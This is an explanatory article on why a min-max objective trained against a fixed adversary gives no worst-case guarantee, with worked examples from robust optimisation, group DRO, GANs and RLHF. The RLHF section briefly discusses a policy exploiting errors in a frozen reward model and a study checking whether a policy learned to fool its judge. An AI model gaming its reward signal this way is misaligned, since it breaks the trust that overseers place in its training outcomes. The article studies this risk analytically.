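# Why a min-max objective with a fixed adversary gives no worst-case guarantee

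## What a min-max objective is and what it promises

A min-max objective scores each option by its worst possible outcome and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Statisticians, engineers and economists use it to make decisions under uncertainty. Machine learning researchers use it to train models that should keep working when their data change or when someone tampers with their inputs.

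The rule has two players. The outer player picks a setting $\theta$, for instance the weights of a neural network, and aims for a low loss. The inner player, or adversary, sees $\theta$ and replies with the case $q$ that makes the loss as high as possible. Write $f(\theta, q)$ for the loss when $\theta$ meets $q$, and $Q$ for the uncertainty set, which holds all the cases open to the adversary. The objective is then

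$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q \in Q} \; f(\theta, q).$$

Two children who share a cake by "I cut, you choose" are playing this game. Suppose the left piece is a fraction $\theta$ of the cake, and the cutter's loss is the fraction the other child takes. If the chooser takes the bigger piece, the loss is the larger of $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, which the cutter minimizes by cutting the cake in half. The cutter then loses exactly half whichever piece the chooser takes, so the cutter doesn't need to know how the chooser tends to choose.

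Abraham Wald brought the principle into statistical decision theory with *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945) and then *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), which drew on the theory of two-person games. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich describes the game as one in which the decision maker moves first and "Nature" then chooses the worst state for that decision.

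### Why a small inner maximum is a guarantee

The worst-case risk of a given $\theta$ is the largest loss that any case in the uncertainty set can inflict on it:

$$R(\theta) = \max_{q \in Q} f(\theta, q).$$

Suppose $R(\theta) = 0.1$. Then $f(\theta, q) \le 0.1$ for every $q$ in $Q$, because no value can exceed the maximum. This bound requires no assumption about which cases are likely. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, make the same point about image classifiers. If the loss is small at the inner maximum, then by definition no allowed attack fools the network.

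The guarantee comes entirely from the inner maximisation. Even a randomly chosen $\theta$ has a guarantee once someone has computed $R(\theta)$, though the guaranteed value will probably be high. Minimising over $\theta$ lowers this value but doesn't affect whether the guarantee holds.

The guarantee also doesn't require the players to reach an equilibrium. Sniedovich gives an example with two decisions and two states, where higher payoffs are better. Decision A yields 2 in the first state and 3 in the second, while decision B yields 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The cautious choice is A, because its worst payoff is 2 and B's is 1. If Nature were sure to stay in the first state, the decision maker would do better to switch to B and get 4. The solution is therefore unstable, but A still guarantees at least 2.

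The guarantee does not cover anything outside $Q$. Another of Sniedovich's examples shows how much this can matter. A planner must choose among five levels of protection for a large public facility, and the entries give the total cost of building and damage, in millions of dollars, under five disaster scenarios.

| Protection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
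| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The min-max rule selects "very high", with a guarantee of 12, even though it is the most expensive of the five projects in every scenario except the last. If we leave out scenario 5, perhaps because nobody thought of it, the worst cases become 9, 8, 8, 6 and 12, and the rule selects "high", with a guarantee of 6. That guarantee is correct for the remaining scenarios, but if scenario 5 happens, the project costs 13. A larger uncertainty set therefore extends the guarantee to more cases, usually with a more cautious and more expensive choice, while a smaller set gives a lower guaranteed cost that covers fewer cases.

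### An adversary that chooses the data

In robust training, $q$ is a probability distribution over data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on data from a single distribution $P_0$. Distributionally robust optimisation, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey at length, minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{P}$:

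$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; Z)],$$

where $Z$ is a data point and $\ell$ the loss on it. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem" and treat it as the feature that sets the field apart from other kinds of optimisation.

One way to choose the set is to include every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of $P_0$, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) do in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. This distance is the least average cost of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other. A collection of photographs with every image shifted by a pixel is therefore close to the original, while a collection showing quite different objects is far away.

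Here a "distributional guarantee" is a single upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution in a set, including distributions from which nobody has collected data. It bounds an average, so the loss on individual data points may still be much higher. The guarantee helps a user only if the data the model will be used on come from a distribution in the set.

Adversarial training gives the adversary a more local power. Mądry and colleagues write it as a saddle-point problem:

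$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

An image $x$ and its correct label $y$ come from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The adversary looks for the disturbance $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss $L$ the most when added to $x$. It must choose $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, which might let every pixel change by some small amount. The inner problem is to attack a given network, and the outer problem is to train a network that withstands the attack.

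*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that an adversary who perturbs single data points is a special case of one who perturbs a whole distribution, in the sense that the two inflict the same loss. Both choose their perturbations after seeing the model, which is why *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) calls this a strong notion of adversary. Sinha and colleagues warn that the heuristics usually used in practice may miss the true maximum.

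*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains both players in a min-max problem for self-driving cars. The outer player is a driving policy, and the adversary generates the movements of the surrounding traffic. An inner loop updates the traffic generator towards manoeuvres that hurt the current policy. An outer loop then holds the generator fixed while the policy improves against it, and then the cycle repeats. Fixing the adversary for one step is a normal part of the method, and the problem this report addresses arises when the adversary is never updated again.

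### An adversary that scores the output

The adversary can also be a critic: a model that scores the outer player's outputs and whose score serves as the training signal. Generative adversarial networks work this way. A generator turns random noise into, say, images, while the critic learns to tell these from real ones. In one common version the loss is the critic's average score on real images minus its average score on generated ones:

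$$f(\theta, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{real}}[q(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \theta}[q(y)].$$

The critic is trained to widen this difference and the generator to narrow it. If the largest difference over all critics in $Q$ is close to zero, then every critic in $Q$ gives the generated and real images nearly the same average score. If $Q$ is the set of all critics whose score changes no faster than the image, the largest difference equals a Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

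With a critic, a "distributional guarantee" means that the output distribution is close to a target. This guarantee depends on the maximum over critics, just as the bound in robust training depends on its maximum. Matching the target's score on one particular critic may mean very little. For example, if the critic measures only average brightness, a set of plain grey squares with the right brightness will match the target's score.

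### Training a language model against a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model against a critic. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so they learn the critic from people's comparisons of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

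Developers begin with a language model that has read a great deal of text and fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second network, the reward model $r$, on these choices. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ with probability

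$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and training looks for the $r$ under which the recorded choices are most probable. A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to winning about 88% of comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score means something only next to another score.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy and denoted $\pi$, writes answers to prompts. The reward model gives each complete answer one score, and the optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This loop then repeats with new answers from the updated policy. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for this last stage.

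The score $r$ is a proxy reward, the quantity that training optimises. It stands for the true reward, $r^*$, which here is how good people would really judge the answer to be. We can expect the two to differ for at least two reasons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that the true human reward generally lies outside the class of functions that the reward model can represent, in which case more data alone would not make the two equal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, adds that people compared answers from one distribution while the trained policy produces answers from another. The reward model may therefore be accurate on answers like those people compared but wrong on those the trained policy produces.

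A policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit such errors, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the usual safeguard, a penalty on moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reference policy is a static copy of the language model, most often from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely give. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3 to the average. With $\beta = 0.1$, this subtracts 0.23 points of reward, so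 the answer has to score correspondingly higher to make up for it. Most implementations still use this penalty, according to Lambert, but *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops it because such a model can move very far from its starting point. *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward with a check of the final answer.

The penalised objective has an exact solution, a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Improving this objective also means moving closer to a target, here the exact solution, with distance measured by KL divergence. But the target depends on $r$ instead of the desired $r^*$, so a policy could match it exactly and still write answers that people dislike.

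The reward model usually stays frozen during a training run. Developers may replace it between runs, and *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) notes that they often alternate reward learning and policy training in rounds. Within a run, the policy drifts while the reward model stays the same, which *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) identifies as a source of misaligned rewards. This drift need not cause problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge once, on answers from four other models, then froze it and trained a small language model against it. It checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key and found no sign that the policy had learned to fool the judge. That result is a measurement of those runs, whereas a min-max objective promises a guarantee that holds before anyone measures.

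To get such a guarantee for a learned reward, one could let $Q$ contain all the reward functions that fit the human comparisons reasonably well, with their scores measured from a common zero, and define the loss as the negative of the average reward. For each policy, the adversary would choose the reward function in $Q$ that gives that policy the lowest average reward. If the true reward were in $Q$, the worst-case risk would be an upper bound on the true loss. Ordinary training instead picks one reward function $q_0$ from $Q$ at the start and keeps it, so $q_0$ is a fixed, or frozen, adversary.

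Suppose the chooser in the cake example has announced that he will always take the left piece. The cutter can then make the left piece one per cent of the cake and record a loss of 0.01, although the worst-case risk of that cut is 0.99. The rules still allow the chooser to take either piece, just as a training objective may still contain a "max". But if nobody computes that inner maximum, a low recorded loss does not guarantee a low worst-case risk.

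## Why the loss against one fixed adversary understates the worst case

Consider a model with one adjustable number $x$ between 0 and 1, which serves two groups of users. Its loss is $x^2$ on group A and $(1-x)^2$ on group B, so A does best at $x=0$ and B at $x=1$. The adversary chooses the mix of groups that the model will face, and the uncertainty set contains every possible mix. If A has weight $w$ in the mix, the loss is

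$$f(x, w) = w\,x^2 + (1-w)(1-x)^2.$$

A weighted average of the two losses can't exceed the larger one, so the adversary maximizes it by putting all the weight on the group with the higher loss. The worst-case risk is therefore $R(x) = \max\{x^2, (1-x)^2\}$. It is lowest at $x = 0.5$, where both groups have a loss of 0.25.

Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the training data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which patients are grouped by the combination of tests they received. Each group's weight then reflects how often doctors ordered that combination when the data were collected, and doctors may change their habits. Even if they don't, the average loss may be low while the loss on a small group is high.

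Suppose 90% of the training data come from group A. Training then minimises $f(x, 0.9)$, which gives $x = 0.1$. The reported loss is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$, but the loss on group B is 0.81, nine times as high.

### A lower bound where a guarantee needs an upper bound

The same thing can happen with any loss and any uncertainty set. Let $q_0$ be a fixed adversary from the set $Q$. Then for every $\theta$,

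$$f(\theta, q_0) \;\le\; \max_{q \in Q} f(\theta, q) = R(\theta),$$

because $q_0$ is one of the options over which the maximum runs. The loss against a fixed adversary is thus a lower bound on the worst-case risk, whereas a guarantee has to be an upper bound. If we know only that the loss against $q_0$ is 0.09, we know that the worst-case risk is at least 0.09, and it could be 0.1 or 0.81. A fixed adversary can therefore show that a model is bad, because a high loss against $q_0$ means a worst-case risk at least as high. It can't show that a model is good.

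Minimising over $\theta$ doesn't repair this. Let $\theta^*$ be the min-max solution, the setting with the lowest worst-case risk. Then

$$\min_{\theta} f(\theta, q_0) \;\le\; f(\theta^*, q_0) \;\le\; R(\theta^*) = \min_{\theta} \max_{q \in Q} f(\theta, q).$$

The first step holds because the minimum is no larger than the value at any particular $\theta$, and the second is the inequality we already had. So the lowest loss training can reach against a fixed adversary is at most the lowest worst-case risk any model can reach, and it is often much lower.

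In the two-group example, training against a fixed weight $w$ gives $x = 1-w$ and a reported loss of $w(1-w)$. This loss equals 0.25 when $w$ is one half and is smaller for every other weight. With $w = 0.9$, the reported loss is 0.09, much lower than the robust solution's 0.25. But no value of $x$ has a worst-case risk below 0.25, so the reported loss of 0.09 must understate the worst case by at least 0.16. Someone who chose the model with the lower reported loss would choose the less robust one.

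### Training can widen the gap

Call the amount by which the reported loss falls short the inner gap:

$$G(\theta) = R(\theta) - f(\theta, q_0).$$

The gap between the worst-case loss and the loss against the fixed adversary is never negative. It changes with $\theta$, so we can't measure it once and add it to the reported loss. The table shows training against the fixed 90/10 mix, starting from the robust solution, $x = 0.5$.

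| $x$ | Reported loss | Worst-case risk | Inner gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The reported loss falls at every step, and the worst-case risk more than triples. To see why, rearrange the definition of the gap:

$$f(\theta, q_0) = R(\theta) - G(\theta).$$

An optimiser can lower the loss against the fixed adversary by reducing the worst-case risk or by widening the gap between the two, and equal changes in either lower the loss by the same amount. Here the worst-case risk rises by 0.56 but the gap grows by 0.72, so the loss falls by 0.16 and training appears to have helped.

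Training against a fixed adversary isn't always harmful. If the model starts at $x = 1$ instead, the worst-case risk falls from 1 to 0.25 as $x$ moves down to 0.5, so the first part of training makes the model more robust. The worst-case risk then climbs to 0.81 as $x$ moves on to 0.1. The reported loss falls throughout, from 0.9 to 0.09, so it doesn't show when the worst-case risk starts to rise.

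### Freezing an exact worst case

The trouble may be that the 90/10 mix was a poor adversary. Suppose we instead compute the exact worst case for the starting model and freeze it. At $x = 0$ the loss is 0 on group A and 1 on group B, so the worst mix is all B, and the inner gap there is zero.

Training now minimises $(1-x)^2$ alone, which takes the model to $x = 1$ and the reported loss to 0. Meanwhile, the loss on group A rises from 0 to 1. The worst-case risk is still 1, so the gap between it and the reported loss has grown from 0 to 1, the largest value it can take in this example. This happens because the adversary's fixed choice, which gave the highest possible loss at $x=0$, gives the lowest at $x=1$.

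Recomputing the worst case at $x = 1$ would put all the weight on A and move the model back to $x = 0$, and this cycle would repeat forever. Practical methods avoid the cycle by changing the adversary gradually or combining many rounds, which a later section discusses.

The problem also comes up in applied work. In *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*, Brenner and Amin (2026) plan power plants and transmission lines for a model of the Texas grid. In each of twelve rounds, their method computes the worst-case weights on a set of scenario days for the current plan, holds those weights fixed, and solves for the next plan. They point out that the last plan is only a best response to the worst case for the plan before it, so they use the duality methods of the next section to bound how far that last plan could be from the robust optimum on the same scenarios.

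Across 200 runs, the median bound was under 0.7% of the total cost for each method, but the bound exceeded $0.5 billion a year in 36 runs. In half of the runs, one further round changed the plan's cost in an unusually extreme test year by more than $0.5 billion. The authors consider these changes small compared with the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of $4.1 billion, and their comparisons between methods still held after the extra round. The adversary could move the weights only a limited distance from their base values, which probably helps explain why the plans didn't swing back and forth like $x$ in the example. The authors could tell a typical run from a bad one only because they computed the worst case for the final plan afterward.

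### Moving first and the minimax theorem

Freezing the adversary reverses the order of moves: the adversary commits to $q_0$, and the model replies during training. The player who moves second has the advantage of knowing what the other has done, so

$$\min_{\theta} f(\theta, q_0) \;\le\; \max_{q \in Q} \min_{\theta} f(\theta, q) \;\le\; \min_{\theta} \max_{q \in Q} f(\theta, q).$$

The middle term is the best an adversary can do when it moves first. The first inequality holds because an arbitrary $q_0$ can't do better than that and may do worse.

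The second inequality can be strict. Suppose the model chooses a number $x$ and the adversary chooses a number $q$, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is $(x-q)^2$. If the adversary goes first, the model copies its number and the loss is 0. If the model goes first, its best choice is $x = 0.5$. The adversary then picks 0 or 1, and the loss is 0.25.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the order of play doesn't matter in games with two players and finitely many moves, where one player's loss is the other's gain and both may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces "rock" in advance will lose, but announcing a plan to pick each move with probability one third gives the opponent no advantage. Maurice Sion extended this minimax theorem in 1958 to losses that are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) in the first player's choice and concave in the second's, under some conditions on the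 sets of choices. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) explains that the order does matter for losses in general. When the adversary chooses a mix of groups, the loss is linear in the weights, so the concavity condition holds. But the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in the network's parameters, so the convexity condition fails.

Where the theorem does apply, it seems to offer a way out. It implies that there is an equilibrium adversary $q^*$ with

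$$\min_{\theta} f(\theta, q^*) = \min_{\theta} \max_{q \in Q} f(\theta, q),$$

so one might hope to find $q^*$, freeze it, and train against it. But the theorem only equates two values. It doesn't promise that every $\theta$ which does well against $q^*$ also does well against the other adversaries.

The cake from the previous section is enough to show this. Change the losses of the two groups to $x$ and $1-x$. This is the cutter's problem, with $x$ the size of the left piece. The theorem applies, the value of the game is 0.5, and the equilibrium adversary puts half its weight on each group, like a chooser who tosses a fair coin. Freeze that adversary and the loss is

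$$0.5\,x + 0.5\,(1-x) = 0.5$$

for every $x$. Every cut is now optimal, including $x = 0$, where the left piece is empty and the right piece is the whole cake. A chooser who may still choose will take the right piece, so the worst-case risk of that cut is 1. The reported 0.5 is the correct value of the game and understates the risk of this particular cut by half a cake. Against the coin toss the cutter has no reason to move away from an even split, but no reason to stay there either.

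So even an equilibrium adversary gives no worst-case guarantee once it is fixed. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) argues that in most modern applications the practical goal is to minimise the max-function, here $R(\theta)$, not to find an equilibrium.

### When a fixed adversary is enough

The simplest exception is an adversary that is the worst one for every $\theta$, which makes the inner gap zero everywhere. In Sniedovich's table of protection levels, scenario 5 is the most expensive scenario, or tied for it, at every level of protection, so a planner who considered only that scenario would still find the true worst-case cost at each level.

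Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, describe a counterpart in machine learning, where one group's examples come from bad cameras and its loss is therefore always higher than every other group's. The robust problem then amounts to training for that group alone. They consider this a drawback of the plain min-max objective, because it allows a massive loss of performance on all other groups for a small gain on the bad images. They propose subtracting a "calibration constant" from each group's loss before taking the maximum, for instance the lowest loss the model could reach if trained for that group only.

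An equilibrium adversary is also enough if the model's problem is strictly convex, which rules out flat stretches like the one in the cake example. With the earlier losses $x^2$ and $(1-x)^2$ and the weights frozen at half and half, the average has a single lowest point, $x = 0.5$, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. When the minimax theorem applies, the robust solution is always a best response to $q^*$. Strict convexity allows only one best response, so training that runs to the minimum must end at the robust solution.

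This exception, however, holds only at the end of training and only with the right weights. At $x = 0.3$, the loss against the half-and-half adversary is 0.29, but the worst-case risk is 0.49. With 60/40 weights instead of 50/50, training stops at $x = 0.4$, where the loss is 0.24 but the worst-case risk is 0.36.

The remaining exception is a proof that the inner gap is at most some number $\varepsilon$ for every $\theta$ that training could reach. Then

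$$R(\theta) \le f(\theta, q_0) + \varepsilon,$$

and the right-hand side is an upper bound, as a guarantee requires. How useful it is depends on $\varepsilon$. For the 90/10 mix the gap can be as large as 0.9, which gives an upper bound of 0.99 at $x = 0.1$. Since the loss can't exceed 1 in this example, that is hardly worth having.

Suppose, however, that the adversary may only set A's weight between 0.85 and 0.95. The two groups' losses differ by at most 1, so shifting the weights by 0.05 changes the average by at most 0.05. The loss of the model at $x = 0.1$ is therefore guaranteed to be at most 0.14, and its true worst case within this range is 0.13. This guarantee is valid and fairly tight, but it no longer holds if A's share of the users falls to, say, 70%.

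### Fixed weights against an adversary that keeps moving

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison of the two approaches. It studies group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), in which the adversary reweights predefined groups of training examples. The algorithm alternates between small steps that raise the weights of groups with high loss and small steps that update the model under the new weights. The other method fixes the weights at the start, usually so that each group counts equally regardless of its size.

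"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" proves that, for convex losses and under mild conditions on the sets involved, the uncertainty set contains a fixed distribution for which the robust solution minimises the expected loss. Other solutions may minimise the same expected loss and have a higher worst-case loss. For non-convex losses, the paper gives a counterexample with two data points. The robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss gives a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0, whatever the weights. Even when suitable weights exist, they depend on the robust solution, and finding them is no easier than solving the robust problem.

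Słowik and Bottou show that, under weak conditions and even without convexity, every local minimum of the robust problem is a point where some weighted average of the losses has zero slope. But that point can be a local maximum of the average. Their example uses the losses $\tanh(1+\theta)$ and $\tanh(1-\theta)$, each with a tiny quadratic term added so that it has a minimum. The larger of the two losses is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where both are about 0.76. With equal weights, the average has a local maximum there, so training on it moves away from that point. By $\theta = 3$, the average has dropped to about 0.02, while the larger loss has risen to almost 1.

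The two authors doubt that this often happens in very large networks, because the loss surface along their training paths tends to be almost flat in most directions. They conclude that in practice the usual group DRO algorithms differ little from training on one well-chosen mixture. That mixture is hard to choose, since no single training set is robust for every purpose.

They also proved a converse, that any local minimum for fixed weights is a local minimum of *some* robust problem with suitably chosen calibration constants. For the model at $x = 0.1$, the constants are 0.01 for group A and 0.81 for group B. The 90/10 mix therefore solves a min-max problem, but one in which the first 0.81 of B's loss doesn't count.

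Sagawa and colleagues tested how much this matters for real networks on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" often appear when it does. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group of the test data.

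| Dataset | Average-loss training | Fixed equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Fixed weights recovered most of the benefit of group DRO on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI they did slightly worse than no reweighting, apparently because the model concentrated on the rarest group at the expense of others. Equal weights are a guess about which groups will be hard, and on this dataset rarity was a poor guide to difficulty. Group DRO slightly lowered average accuracy, for instance from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% on Waterbirds.

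Fixed weights compared better in later work. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned both methods on the same three datasets and a fourth, CivilComments, which covers toxic comments in online forums. On three of the four, they found no statistically significant difference between group DRO and simply balancing the groups. On CivilComments, fixed reweighting scored 72.0% on the worst group and group DRO scored 69.9%. MultiNLI was again the exception, with 69.6% for fixed reweighting and 78.0% for group DRO.

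This result is consistent with the argument of this section, because even the runs with fixed weights had an inner maximisation, which Idrissi and colleagues carried out after training when they selected a model. They trained many versions and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. With only a handful of groups, they could compute that worst case by measuring accuracy on each group and taking the lowest. When they selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 17.2 points for fixed reweighting and by 14.9 for group DRO, averaged over the four datasets. This kind of selection works for a short list of known groups, but it isn't possible when the uncertainty set contains infinitely many distributions, or reward functions that nobody has written down.

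Group DRO has its own problem with large networks, which can often fit every training example. If the toy model has a separate number for each group, it can bring both losses to zero under any positive weights, fixed or moving. The adversary then can't raise the training loss by changing the weights. With standard settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training and group DRO both reached nearly 100% accuracy on every group in training and the same 41.1% on the worst group in testing. Group DRO did better only when they prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by strongly penalizing large parameters or by stopping early. With the strong penalty, its worst-group test accuracy was 86.7%, against 37.8% for ordinary training.

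*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the weights on the training examples don't affect the final model when a linear model with more parameters than examples is trained with squared loss on linearly independent inputs until the loss reaches zero. This holds whether the weights stay fixed or change at every step. For very wide neural networks, the reweighted model ends up close to the one that ordinary training would give, provided that the weights converge and none of them shrinks to zero. *Contextures* (2025) calls both reweighting and robust optimisation "quite heuristic" and notes that they overfit easily.

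These negative results concern a different gap from the inner gap. When the training loss is zero on every group, the worst case over mixtures of the training examples is also zero, and the bound holds. But the test examples are new, so their distribution lies outside the uncertainty set and the bound doesn't cover it.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with language models in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on about 14,100 reasoning problems. The baseline gave every problem equal weight throughout. In their version, an adversary sorted the problems into groups by how often the current model solved them, and moved weight towards groups with persistently high loss. Both the groups and the weights kept changing because the model improved during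 training.

The adversary raised the share of benchmark problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts, with relative gains of 9.74%, 13.13% and 8.96% for the three model sizes. This is good evidence that weights that adapt to the model train it better than fixed weights. But these are average scores on mathematics benchmarks, so a model could achieve them without improving on its worst group of problems.

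## How a true worst-case distribution is computed and certified

When there are only a few groups, measuring the loss on each one finds the worst case. When the adversary may choose any distribution close to the data, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) calculates the worst case. The user supplies a reference distribution $P_0$, usually the training data with equal weight on each example, and a limit on how far the adversary's distribution may be from it.

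### How far the adversary may go

The simplest limit is a cap on the density ratio $q(z)/p_0(z)$, which is how many times as common a case is under the adversary's distribution as under the reference. With a cap of 5, the adversary can make any case up to five times as common. Suppose a model has loss 0 on 90% of cases and loss 1 on the other 10%, for an average loss of 0.1. The adversary raises the average loss most by making the cases with loss 1 five times as common. They then make up half of all cases, and the worst-case risk is 0.5.

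Other constraints limit the total amount of reweighting. If $t$ is the density ratio, the KL divergence is the average of $t \log t$ under $P_0$, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of $(t-1)^2$. In the example, the ratio is 5 for the bad cases and 5/9 for the good ones, so the KL divergence is 0.51 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.78. An adversary allowed either of these divergences could therefore also raise the risk to 0.5.

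The three limits give different results when bad cases are rarer. If only one case in a thousand is bad, the cap of 5 lets the adversary raise the share of bad cases to 0.5%. The same chi-squared budget as before allows about 4%, and the same KL budget about 13%. Two guarantees that are similar on one problem may therefore differ by a factor of 26 on another.

A Wasserstein adversary moves data points instead of reweighting them, so unlike any of these adversaries, it can use cases that the reference distribution lacks. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares the worst-case distributions of customer demand under a Wasserstein limit and under a limit on the Burg entropy divergence. The Burg adversary produced distributions with gaps in them, and the paper describes the Wasserstein ones as more realistic. Early DRO limited only moments, such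 as the mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues trace this approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order, and they object that very different distributions can have the same moments.

### Solving, stepping and solving again

Training alternates between solving for the worst distribution at the current $\theta$ and taking a gradient step on the loss under that distribution.

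This example uses the two-group model from the previous section, with loss $x^2$ on group A and $(1-x)^2$ on group B. The reference is the 90/10 mix and the density ratio is capped at 5, so the adversary can raise B's share from 10% to at most 50%, or lower it to zero. At the starting point $x = 0.9$, A has the higher loss, so the worst mix is all A. The table shows gradient steps of size 0.25, once with the worst mix recomputed at every step and once with the first mix kept fixed.

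| Step | $x$, re-solved | Worst-case risk | $x$, frozen | Reported loss | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.253 | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.253 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.251 | 0.225 | 0.051 | 0.326 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.250 | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.400 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The first step is the same in both runs. At $x = 0.45$ group B has the higher loss, so the re-solved adversary switches to the 50/50 mix and $x$ moves back towards 0.5. With the frozen adversary, $x$ keeps falling to 0, where the loss measured under that adversary is zero.

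### Why the gradient belongs to the current maximiser

The gradient steps above treated the mix as a constant, even though the worst mix depends on $x$. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, justifies this. Suppose that the adversary's set is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that the gradient of $f$ in $\theta$ varies continuously. If $q^*$ is the only maximiser at $\theta$, then

$$\nabla R(\theta) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta, q^*).$$

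A small change in $\theta$ can both change the loss under $q^*$ and move the maximiser. Because $q^*$ maximises the risk at the current $\theta$, a small move of the maximiser has no first-order effect on the worst-case risk. We can therefore compute the first-order change in the worst-case risk with $q^*$ held fixed.

This argument fails for a distribution that used to be the maximiser but no longer is. After one step, at $x = 0.45$ in the table, the gradient under the old all-A mix is 0.9, so training against this frozen adversary lowers $x$. The gradient of the worst-case risk is $-0.1$, so training should raise $x$ to reduce that risk.

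Ties cause trouble too. When several choices maximise the loss, the slope of $R$ in a direction $d$ is the largest of their slopes in that direction:

$$R'(\theta; d) = \max_{q^* \in Q^*(\theta)} \; d^\top \nabla_\theta f(\theta, q^*),$$

where $Q^*(\theta)$ is the set of maximisers. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives a one-line example. If the loss is $x\delta$ and the adversary picks $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1, the worst-case loss is $|x|$. At $x = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1 and suggests moving left, but $|x|$ rises on both sides of zero.

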